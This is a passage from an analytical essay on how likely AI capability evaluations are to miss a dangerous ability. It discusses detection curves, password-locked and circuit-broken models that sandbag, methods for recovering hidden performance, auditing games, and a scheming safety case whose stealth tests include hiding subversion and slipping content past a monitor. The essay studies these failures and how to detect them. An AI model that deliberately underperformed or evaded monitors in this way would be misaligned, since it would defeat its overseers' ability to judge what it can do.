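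They were still uneasy about this and drew a second map, assuming that neither beacon had worked. A new search found the wreck on 3 April 2011, after about a week, at a depth of about 14,000 feet. It lay in an area that the acoustic search had covered thoroughly and where the second map showed a high probability. A recovered beacon gave no signal when the investigators connected it to a fully charged battery. Stone and colleagues concluded that both beacons had probably failed.

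One miss cannot show that 23% was too low, since events with that probability are common. But the analysts do seem to have underestimated the common cause when they applied the figure. They describe multiplying a location's miss probability by 0.23 for each ship's track that passed within range, which would give 5% for two passes. A dead beacon stays dead on later passes, so their own assumptions about survival and hearing imply a miss probability of about 17% for two passes and at least 16% for any number of passes.

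Stone and colleagues say it would have been better to calculate a joint probability distribution for location and beacon failure. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, adds that the investigators would then have had one map instead of two, and a probability that the beacons had failed. That probability would have risen each time a sonar search outside the acoustic area found nothing.

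## Measuring detection on models known to have the ability

A search team can measure how well it hears a beacon by sinking a working one and listening for it. With such a measurement, the Air France analysts would still have had to judge whether a beacon survives a crash, but not whether a ship would hear a surviving beacon. Kaur proposes measuring the detection probability of an evaluation in the same way, using a reference model, meaning a model known to have the ability. The evaluators run the whole campaign without knowing what the model can do, and the developer counts how often they report the ability.

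### Specimens with known flaws

Engineers measure detection in this way for inspections of aircraft parts and welds. They test inspectors on specimens with cracks of known size, mixed with sound specimens, and record which cracks the inspectors report. They then fit a curve that gives the probability of detection at each size. A common choice is

ln(odds of detection) = a + b × ln(crack length)

Suppose an inspector finds half of all 1 mm cracks, and that the odds of detection rise ninefold each time the length doubles (a = 0 and b = 3.17, with lengths in millimetres):

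| Crack length | Odds of detection | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 mm | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 mm | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 4 mm | 81 to 1 | 99% |

An inspector who misses half of all 1 mm cracks would still look almost perfect on a test that contained mostly 4 mm cracks. Showing with 95% confidence that an inspector finds at least 90% of cracks of a given size takes at least 29 tries without a miss, because an inspector who finds exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of finding all 29. By the same arithmetic, a developer that wants to show a detection probability of at least 80% with 95% confidence needs 14 detections in 14 runs.

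For a model, the closest counterpart of crack length is how far the ability exceeds the threshold in its definition. In the invented example, the threshold is one working exploit in ten attempts. Suppose a campaign makes five independent attempts under conditions in which the ability can appear, and the scorer recognises every exploit. The campaign would have a 41% chance of detecting a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts, an 83% chance if the model succeeds in 30%, and a 97% chance if it succeeds in 50%. If the developer measures detection on a reference model that succeeds half the time, it will greatly overestimate its chance of detecting a model that only just has the ability.

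Two models with the same success rate can also differ in how much capability elicitation they need to reach it. One may need only a plain request, while another may need special tools or further training. The developer therefore needs reference models that vary in both success rate and the elicitation they require. Even then, the comparison with cracks is limited, because a crack doesn't react to the inspector, while a more capable model may be better at recognising a test. Detection could then become less likely as the ability grows.

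### A detection curve without specimens

Often there is no reference model because nobody has yet built a model with the ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a theoretical model for this situation. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity. A model's true level is y_t, and the developer wants to know whether it exceeds a threshold, y*. The evaluation's result is the highest level at which any test detects something. Tests aimed above the true level never detect anything, so false alarms can't happen.

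The key quantity is the test sensitivity, r(u), which is the rate at which tests detect the model's danger at level u. Let F(y) be the probability that the highest detection is at level y or below. For the highest detection to fall in a narrow band of width dy at level y, two things must happen. The tests in that band must detect something, which has probability r(y) dy, and no test above the band may do so, which has probability F(y). F therefore grows across the band by r(y) × F(y) × dy, which means that

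F′(y) / F(y) = r(y)

The left side is the slope of ln F. Adding up this slope from the threshold to the true level gives ln F(y_t) − ln F(y*). Since no detection can lie above the true level, F(y_t) is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The evaluation misses the crossing if its highest detection is no higher than the threshold, so

miss probability = F(y*) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

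If the sensitivity is constant, the integral is just the sensitivity multiplied by the distance between the threshold and the true level.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and two sets of tests. Their results match sensitivities of 2 for the stronger set and 0.5 for the weaker one. With the weaker set, a model that reaches level 10 has just under a 10% chance of going undetected. They then suppose that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because the evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests. The chance that the weaker set misses such a model rises to exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or about 40%. For the stronger set, the chance rises only to about 10%, because that set detects most models between levels 5 and 6.

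The formula also gives the miss probability for models that are less far over the threshold, which amounts to a detection curve:

| True level | Weaker set, even testing | Weaker set, sparse above 6 | Stronger set, sparse above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61% | 61% | 14% |
| 7 | 37% | 55% | 12% |
| 8 | 22% | 50% | 11% |
| 10 | 8% | 41% | 9% |

With even testing, a model well over the threshold is much easier to detect than one just over it, but with sparse testing, the most dangerous models are almost as hard to detect as the borderline ones. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold into the sparsely tested range, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80% for both sets.

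Moving the sensitive tests above level 6 and leaving the sparse ones below it doesn't solve the problem. The weaker set would then miss only 12% of models at level 10, but on average it would detect the crossing about one level later than it would with even testing. By then, a developer that releases a new model at each level would have released one additional dangerous model.

Experts still have to judge r. Bova and colleagues considered published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, and concluded that sensitivities are hard to infer from them. Real evaluations combine several sets of tests and can give false alarms, and interpreting them would take further experiments on how well each measure is calibrated. The answer depends heavily on r. In the invented example, a detection probability of 80% corresponds to an integral of 1.61. If the true sensitivities were half of what the experts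 judged, the miss probability would be 45% instead of 20%, and the chance that the model has the ability after a clean result would be 10.5% instead of 5%.

The derivation also assumes that the chance of passing the easier tests is the same whether or not a model fails the harder ones. Anything that causes failures on both, such as deliberate underperformance, violates that assumption.

### Recovering a hidden ability

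Researchers have made models that hold back an ability they are known to have. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used models that do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. Performance with the password shows how well the model can do the task. The researchers could then try other methods without the password and measure how much of the hidden performance each one recovered.

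Fine-tuning, or further training on demonstrations, worked very well when the demonstrations were good. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. On a task that involved explaining bugs in code, performance stayed well below the ceiling, probably because the model couldn't imitate the source of the demonstrations well.

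The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its full ability, however many demonstrations it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 Anthropic evaluation, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

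They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. It recovered most of the performance on code and on explaining bugs, but only if the locked model already gave good answers sometimes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model's visible performance was so poor that there were few correct answers to reward.

Locking a model after training may make the ability unrealistically easy to recover. In a toy task with very small models, those locked throughout training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, though all of them eventually unlocked.

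In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared more methods on password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" ones, whose ability another technique suppresses. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities but steering, which adds a fixed change to the model's internal activity, could not. For writing code, only fine-tuning worked.

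Le and colleagues dispute the conclusion about steering. They set part of the model's internal activity to the value it takes when the model answers honestly, rather than adding a fixed amount to it. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between hidden and full performance on multiple-choice questions. It needed as few as two to five pairs of examples and did about as well as fine-tuning. On three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap. It failed on circuit-broken models.

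These figures are recovery rates, not detection probabilities. The method needs examples of the same model both performing honestly and holding back, which an evaluator who suspects a new model of holding back may not have. Le and colleagues found that a setting fitted to one cause of underperformance did not work for another, although it did carry over between subjects, for example from school science to hazardous knowledge.

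The preprint *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) shows how much the best method depends on the reference model. It gives accuracy for four models built on Mistral, some from the base version and some from the version trained to follow instructions:

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
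|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| The preprint's own method | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

An evaluator who chose a method by its results on the circuit-broken base model might pick full fine-tuning, at 58%, over worked examples, at 27%. On the locked base model, the two figures are almost exactly reversed. The poor results for fine-tuning on locked models also conflict with those of Greenblatt and Le, so "fine-tuning" is too broad a term to have one success rate. Results can also vary between runs of the same procedure. On the locked base model, five trials of full fine-tuning averaged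 28%, with a reported spread of 17 points either way.

### Testing the whole campaign

The people running the campaign may miss the ability even when their method works on a reference model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested people and methods together. One team, from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, prepared five models, two of which underperformed under some conditions, one on many kinds of task and the other only on hacking puzzles. A second team had to identify those two.

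In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It correctly suspected the model that underperformed on hacking puzzles. But it also suspected all three harmless models, and was willing to clear only the model that underperformed broadly.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It exposed the broad underperformer by fine-tuning it on a single correct demonstration, and it also cleared one of the harmless models. But it ran out of time to try the same fine-tuning on the hacking puzzles, and it lowered its suspicion of the other underperformer below the level that counted as a detection. After the game, the researchers ran that test and found that one demonstration raised the model's score by about 35 percentage points.

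The training method worked on both underperforming models, but the team caught only one in each phase, a different one each time. A developer that used the method's success rate as its detection probability would leave out the deadline and the decisions testers make under it. Evaluators therefore need to run the entire campaign on a reference model, with the usual staff and time limit.

The game also measured false alarms, which experiments that use only models with hidden abilities can't do. The second team wrongly accused all three harmless models in the first phase and two of the three in the second phase. These rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary evaluation, because the first team had given two of the harmless models odd habits to make them look suspicious, and the rules may have encouraged the second team to overstate its confidence. Taylor and colleagues say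 that ten models, including those from a practice game, and a single team are too few to estimate detection rates.

### From reference models to the new model

Suppose that the developer in the invented example has done this on a larger scale. It has run its campaign 20 times on a range of reference models, and the evaluators reported the ability 18 times. A simple way to turn this into a probability is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every detection rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the runs. After k detections in n runs, the average rate is

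(k + 1) / (n + 2) = 19 / 22 = 0.86

and there is a 95% probability that the rate lies between 70% and 97%. The same calculation for one detection in two, which is what Taylor's second team achieved in each phase, gives an average of 50% and a range from 9% to 91%.

The 20 runs should cover many different reference models. Twenty runs on one model would show how reliably the campaign detects the ability in that model, but little about how reliably it does so in others. Both underperforming models in the auditing game came from the same Llama model, so even a much longer game with them would have given limited evidence about other models.

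The 0.86 applies to the new model only if it resembles the reference models in whatever affects detection. Suppose that experts are 60% confident that it does, and that they judge the detection probability to be 0.30 if it doesn't. Then

detection probability = 0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.64

With the original 20% prior and 5% false-alarm probability, a clean result now leaves an 8.7% chance that the model has the ability. If the developer had used 0.86 without adjustment, that chance would have been 3.5%. To justify the 80% in the invented example, the experts would need to be 89% confident of the resemblance.

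More runs on the same kinds of reference model would hardly help:

| Change | Detection probability | Chance of the ability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 detections in 20 runs, 60% confidence | 64% | 8.7% |
| 180 detections in 200 runs, 60% confidence | 66% | 8.3% |
| Perfect detection in unlimited runs, 60% confidence | 72% | 6.9% |
| 18 detections in 20 runs, 80% confidence | 75% | 6.2% |

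At two weeks per campaign, 200 runs would take 400 team-weeks and lower the final figure by less than half a percentage point. Raising the experts' confidence that the reference models match the new model from 60% to 80% would lower it more than a perfect detection record on reference models that may not match. A poor match would also weaken every campaign on the new model, so the misses would be correlated. A second campaign that found nothing would therefore lower the 8.7% to about 5.5%, compared with 3.5% if the misses were independent.

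To get some evidence of how much resemblance between models matters, the developer can leave out one kind of reference model while designing the campaign, then test the campaign on that kind. If detection falls from 90% to 40% whenever a kind is left out, the experts should expect a similar drop for a new model that differs from all the reference models. Results so far give little reason for high confidence. Le's method recovered almost everything from some locked models but nothing from circuit-broken ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes current methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks.

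### Whether capability elicitation can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argued that evaluations can never show the most a model can do. By contrast, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* says that a developer can argue for an upper bound if certain conditions hold. It considers separately whether other people could get more out of the model than the testers did and whether the model would do more in use than in testing.

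The first question is mostly a comparison of skill and labour. A hundred full-time testers probably have more of both than the lone terrorists they stand in for, but they do not have more than all the people who experiment with open models. This difference matters a lot, since the UK institute cites research in which better capability elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. Redwood Research suggests repeating the evaluation as techniques improve. This works if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond to what it finds.

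For the second question, the argument relies on fine-tuning. It requires that a model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, and that training then removes the underperformance.

The first step fails if the model holds back only on tasks that the training set leaves out. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms only on a task about colluding with other AIs, and that task is in the test set, training does not address the underperformance. This happened in the auditing game, where training on other tasks helped to expose the model that underperformed broadly, but not the one that underperformed only on hacking puzzles. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise found that demonstrations from subjects other than the locked ones did little to unlock a model.

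There is better evidence for the second step. Redwood Research reasons that "do not hold back" is a simple rule, so a few examples should be enough to teach it, much as a few examples can stop a model refusing requests. The single demonstrations that worked for Greenblatt and Taylor fit this prediction. But if people can't demonstrate the task as well as the model could do it, the model may learn to perform only at their level, and the experiments with weaker teachers show that this is a problem in practice. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but a model could defeat it by never trying its best strategies, because training can't reward strategies the model doesn't try.

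Reference models can test this reasoning only up to a point, because someone deliberately made each of them underperform, and a model that came to underperform by itself may work differently. Redwood Research replies that if training succeeds against many different kinds of planted underperformance, the exact mechanism probably matters less. That is reasonable, but the Mistral results suggest that the mechanism still matters a good deal for some methods. A more serious limit is that researchers can't measure how much performance a method recovers unless they know the model's best performance, so they can't build a reference model for an ability that nobody can get a model to show by any means.

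Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right that a clean result never strictly excludes an ability, but experts can use Redwood's conditions to help judge the probability of a miss. If the evaluators trained the model on the dangerous task itself, using demonstrations at least as good as the model's best work, the experts have grounds for a low probability. If the training tasks were safer substitutes, or the demonstrators were less skilled than the model might be, the experts should give a higher one.

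Fine-tuning also makes false alarms more likely, because it can teach an ability as well as reveal one. In the auditing game, fine-tuning on a single demonstration raised one harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points. The developer's definition in the invented example excludes further training, so an exploit the model could write only because of the training would be a false alarm.

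Suppose that adding fine-tuning to the campaign cuts the miss probability for models that hide the ability from 80% to 20%. The overall miss probability then falls from 20% to 14%, according to the earlier table of forms. Suppose also that the false-alarm probability rises from 5% to 15%. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability would be 4%, down from 5%. But if the evaluation found the ability, the chance that the model has it would be 59% instead of 80%. The developer would need to check such a finding by asking a skilled team to get a working exploit from the model without the extra training.

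## Expert judgement in AI evaluations, and how accurate it has been

People have judged the results of real AI evaluations, but they have not always judged the likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs. Outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety argument did consider these likelihoods, asking how expected the test results were if the model had an ability and if it lacked it, but they did not publish their estimates. Anthropic instead asked its staff how likely its model was to have an ability. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, asked experts how likely a cyberattack was to succeed if the attacker's model had reached a given benchmark score.

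### Weighing DeepMind's tests for scheming

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. To do this, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own deployment and being able to use them. Gemini did poorly on tests of both abilities.

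*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six reviewed this argument over three months. Two members weighed the test results. For each claim, they asked whether the results would be more expected if the claim were true or false. Because the main claims are that the model lacks an ability, this likelihood ratio is the inverse of the one in the earlier formula. For the clean result in the invented example, it would be 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 in favour of the claim.

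The reviewers gave three reasons for withholding their numbers. The likelihoods were highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use. They graded the evidence in words instead, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
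|---|---|---|
| The tests are a fair guide to the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

Their reasons for these grades are mostly judgements about how likely a model is to fail a task despite having the ability it tests. They gave more weight to two stealth tasks because a very stealthy model should do well at both. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion and then hide what it had done. In the other, it had to word prohibited content so that a monitoring system would not catch it. They gave less weight to a longer task about strategic rule-breaking because a stealthy model could also fail it through poor planning.

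The last row of the table is weaker because stealth in real use may take forms that the tests don't cover. Suppose half of dangerously stealthy models have a form that the tests always miss, and the tests miss the other half 20% of the time. The average miss probability is then 60%. With the usual false-alarm probability of 5%, a clean result would lower a 20% prior only to 14%, compared with 5% if the tests covered every form.

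Overlap between tests can make an even bigger difference. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks require the model to recognise that it must change a configuration file to finish its work. Suppose that an aware model has an even chance of failing any one task and that an unaware model always fails. If the eleven tasks were independent, an aware model would fail them all once in 2,048 times, and a 20% prior probability that the model is aware would fall to 0.01%. But if a model either spots the configuration trick every time or never does, the nine tasks count as one, leaving three independent tasks. An aware model would then fail them all one time in eight, and the 20% would fall only to 3%. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues refused to count the eleven tasks as independent evidence.

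The two halves of the safety case can also fail together. The case holds if the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. If each ability had a 5% chance of being present despite the tests, and these chances were independent, the model would have both with a probability of 0.25%. But Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind did not prove that the model performed as well as it could. A model that deliberately underperformed would fail both sets of tests, and if this were the only way for either ability to go undetected, the chance that the tested model had both would be 5%.

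The reviewers were right that a single precise figure would have hidden these problems, but verbal grades are still subjective. One reader may take "weak confirmation" to mean a likelihood ratio of 0.9, while another takes it to mean 0.5. A 20% prior would fall to 18% for the first reader and 11% for the second, and neither would notice that they disagreed. If the reviewers had published a number for each step along with their reasons, readers could have replaced any numbers they found implausible.

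The two reviewers who did the weighing valued the exercise because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they found that the outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend it to other reviewers who have the time.

The team set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards its own argument. This is a sensible way to look for gaps, and the team found some that no likelihood could have revealed. For example, it noted that a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in 2024 without any stealth. But someone who judges a detection probability should be as willing to give a high figure as a low one, so a developer should probably ask different people to look for gaps and to judge probabilities.

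### Asking Anthropic's staff directly

Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer rule much out. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software.

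This question asks for the probability of an ability given everything the respondent knows. The answer combines the prior, the test results and the respondent's experience of the model, so no one can tell from it how good the respondent thought the tests were.

The survey did not collect that probability in a useful form. METR, whose review agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with its evidence, found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. In the invented example, an expert's estimate falls from 20% before the evaluation to 5% after a clean result. The expert would choose the same answer both times, so a survey with these options could not register the effect of the evaluation.

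Five of the 16 participants initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, though it thought this person "was clearly answering something different". According to METR, the accurate result was that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly.

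METR worried that people might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations, found no reason to suspect strong pressure and rated this a minor issue. But following up only one kind of answer biases the result even if every conversation is fair. Suppose eight of the 16 really think the chance is at least 50%, and everyone has a one-in-four chance of ticking the wrong box. On average, eight people tick the higher box, six because they mean it and two by mistake. A careful follow-up with those eight corrects the two mistakes, but nobody contacts the two people who ticked the lower box by mistake, so the survey finds six people instead of eight.

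The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and its opening explained the answers would help the company rule that level in or out. The table with the crucial question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do.

If Anthropic's explanation is right, some of the five answered a different question from the one it meant to ask. The clarity test is meant to prevent this, and a trial run with a few colleagues might have exposed the problem before the survey. METR also objected to the threshold. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction, AI research would not be fully automated, but it could still speed up enough to cause the harms that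 Anthropic feared.

METR suggested several improvements:

- Add an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people give any percentage.
- Ask more people, and report what access they had to the model and for how long.
- Word the survey neutrally.
- Collect other evidence, such as changes in the efficiency of AI algorithms and in spending on AI research.

Letting people give percentages would help most, because it would show how their answers changed when new evidence arrived. Asking more people would reduce chance variation but not shared errors. METR was especially sceptical that staff could judge how much more capability better elicitation might get out of a model they had hardly used. Suppose that, if the model had the ability, there would be a 10% chance that nobody at the company had yet found the tools to bring it out, and everyone would therefore answer "unlikely".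 By the earlier formula for the floor, a 20% prior that the model has the ability could not then fall below 2.4%, however many people answered.

METR finished its review on the understanding that Anthropic would correct its report by explaining that one person had never directly answered, and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the improved software, to match the survey. These changes make the account of the survey more accurate without making the answers more informative. Anthropic also gave METR evidence from outside the survey, including examples of mistakes the model had made, and this meaningfully lowered METR's estimate of the risk.

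### From a benchmark score to an attack

In SaferAI's studies, experts estimate what would follow from a given test result. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot based on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle's difficulty is measured by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle a language model could solve and estimated how likely a criminal group with access to that model was to create working malware. The researchers told them that a group without a model would succeed 25% of the time.

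The experts thought that the language models of the time would raise the group's chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. These are probabilities of an outcome given a score, not likelihoods. Odds of 1.5 (60%) are 4.5 times as high as odds of 0.33 (25%), but 4.5 is not a likelihood ratio, because the 25% is the chance of success without a model, not the experts' belief before they saw evidence. The odds rise because the model helps the criminals, not because its score is a sign that they will succeed.

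The question also assumes that the benchmark has found the model's true limit. To allow for a latent ability, a developer would have to combine the experts' answers with a detection probability. Suppose that the evaluation finds only a modest ability, which would give the criminals a 30% chance, and that there is a 5% chance that it missed an ability that would give them 60%. Their overall chance is then

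0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 31.5%

If the chance of a missed ability were 12%, as it was earlier with a detection probability of 50%, the result would be 33.6%. SaferAI's experts gave figures like the 30% and the 60%, but their answers give no basis for the 5%.

Nine experts attended the pilot, and seven of them answered every question. The researchers discarded answers from two of those seven because they had misunderstood the question. The experts split into two groups and followed the IDEA procedure, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. On the easiest puzzle, one expert first gave 75% and dropped to 30% after the discussion, while everyone else started between 25% and 35%. Some participants felt pushed to raise their answer with each puzzle because they saw the puzzles in order of difficulty.

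After their discussions, the two groups disagreed about what the puzzle results showed. One reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development was messier than an isolated puzzle, and that few criminals would know how to use a model well. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) calculate that the groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Running the model on more puzzles could not have resolved the disagreement. Murray and colleagues instead recommend tests that resemble the real task more closely, and combinations of tests with different weaknesses.

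The pilot's wording also did not specify whether a model had to solve a puzzle once or reliably. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) define the hardest task a model can solve as one it solves more than nine times in ten, provided it can also do easier tasks and usually fails at harder ones. This definition would make it easier for two experts to imagine the same model.

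Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the method on a larger scale in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. These experts estimated how AI would change each part of a ransomware attack on a smaller company, from the number of criminals who would try it to the size of the ransom. A full set had 50 estimates, each with a range, covering ten quantities at five levels of ability.

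The researchers could not check these estimates against the truth, so they checked whether each expert's confidence was reasonable. Someone who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues has reason to be less certain and should give a wider range. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts hardly adjusted for disagreement. One apparently ignored the starting figure the researchers supplied and gave an estimate only a third as large. Another gave the same answer at every level of ability. Experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

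### Language models as experts

SaferAI had nine attack scenarios, and each could take up to a month of the experts' part-time work, so the team also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply when a risk model combines the parts of an attack, and some of the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the language model's.

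The language model's estimates were also sometimes incoherent. SaferAI told the model that an attacker's AI could do every task up to a certain difficulty, so raising that difficulty should never have lowered the estimated chance that the attack would succeed, but it sometimes did. For tests of similar abilities on two different benchmarks, the model's estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The team took this as a sign of internal consistency, though consistent estimates can still be wrong, whether they come from a language model or a human expert.

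Lorenz and Fritz repeated both studies with other language models. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 percentage points, on average, of those from the human group that gave the higher estimates. The two human groups were more than three times as far apart. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from the higher group's by 12.8 points. Closeness to one group is weak evidence of accuracy, because it meant being far from the other group, and nobody knows which group was right.

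One disagreement came from the wording of a question. The ransomware materials gave a 30% chance that a victim would pay and an average payment of $550,000 from those who did. Most of the simulated experts based their payment estimates on the product of the two, $165,000, which is the average over all victims. Lorenz and Fritz found this in the models' written reasoning. After they stated explicitly that the question covered only victims who pay, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of ability. An expert could easily make the same mistake with a detection probability by averaging over models that may lack the ability instead of assuming that the model has it. In the invented example, that expert would answer 20% instead of 80%.

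Five specialists simulated by one language model do not give five independent opinions. In the ransomware study, estimates from two specialists simulated by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average before they saw a summary of each other's arguments, and by 0.5 afterwards. Estimates from the same specialist simulated by two models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 afterwards. Any mistake that comes from a model's training will probably appear in all the specialists it simulates, so a developer that uses such panels should compare several models and keep the first-round answers. When the panel is judging a new model's ability to hide what it can do, a further worry is that the model simulating the experts may be related to the new model.

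*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop held that year, ranks human specialists as the most valid source of estimates but notes that they are scarce. It treats skilled forecasters as a partial substitute. It also treats simulated experts as a possible replacement or supplement, used in the same structured procedures as people.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

Benchmark scores allow a more direct test of accuracy because the true score is known. Lorenz and Fritz used other researchers' results for many AI agents on three hacking benchmarks. They hid one score at a time, gave a simulated panel the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents and tasks, and had it predict the missing score. Predictions from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other scores.

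The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. They gave a range of plausible values with each prediction, but only 39% to 80% of the ranges contained the true score, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent outperformed every agent the panel could see. This case matters most for dangerous abilities, because developers usually test models they expect to be stronger than earlier ones.

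Lorenz and Fritz also found that the panels' accuracy depended mostly on being told the agents' names. When they hid the names of both the agents and the benchmark, two of the three correlations between predicted and actual scores were negative. Describing the benchmark hardly helped. The panels mainly knew which AI systems were strong, not how the tests worked. This is partly because all the agents on a benchmark faced the same test, but it still means that the good predictions give little evidence of skill at judging a test.

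People can misjudge AI even when they are using it. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced software developers did on their own projects. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%. The tasks took them 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but the result was less reliable because many developers would no longer do some of their tasks without AI. METR thought AI was probably saving developers time by then.

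METR cites its experience with such trials as a reason to doubt the Anthropic survey. The trial shows that people who use a tool daily can still misjudge it. But the developers overestimated how useful AI was, and if Anthropic's staff did the same, their answers would have exaggerated the risk. The comparison therefore supports METR's doubts about calibration, but it doesn't show that the survey understated what the model could do.

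Experts have also underestimated AI capabilities. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median specialist put the annual risk of one that killed 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the participants expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030, but tests soon after the survey showed that one already had.

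The participants misjudged when models would pass the test, but the outcome doesn't show whether 1.5% was right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the question was about 2028. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 98.5% if the risk is 1.5%, and 99.7% if it is 0.3%, so it would take almost 250 such years to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Like SaferAI's experts, the participants were judging what would follow from a test result rather than how well the test would detect an ability.

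### From forecasts to detection probabilities

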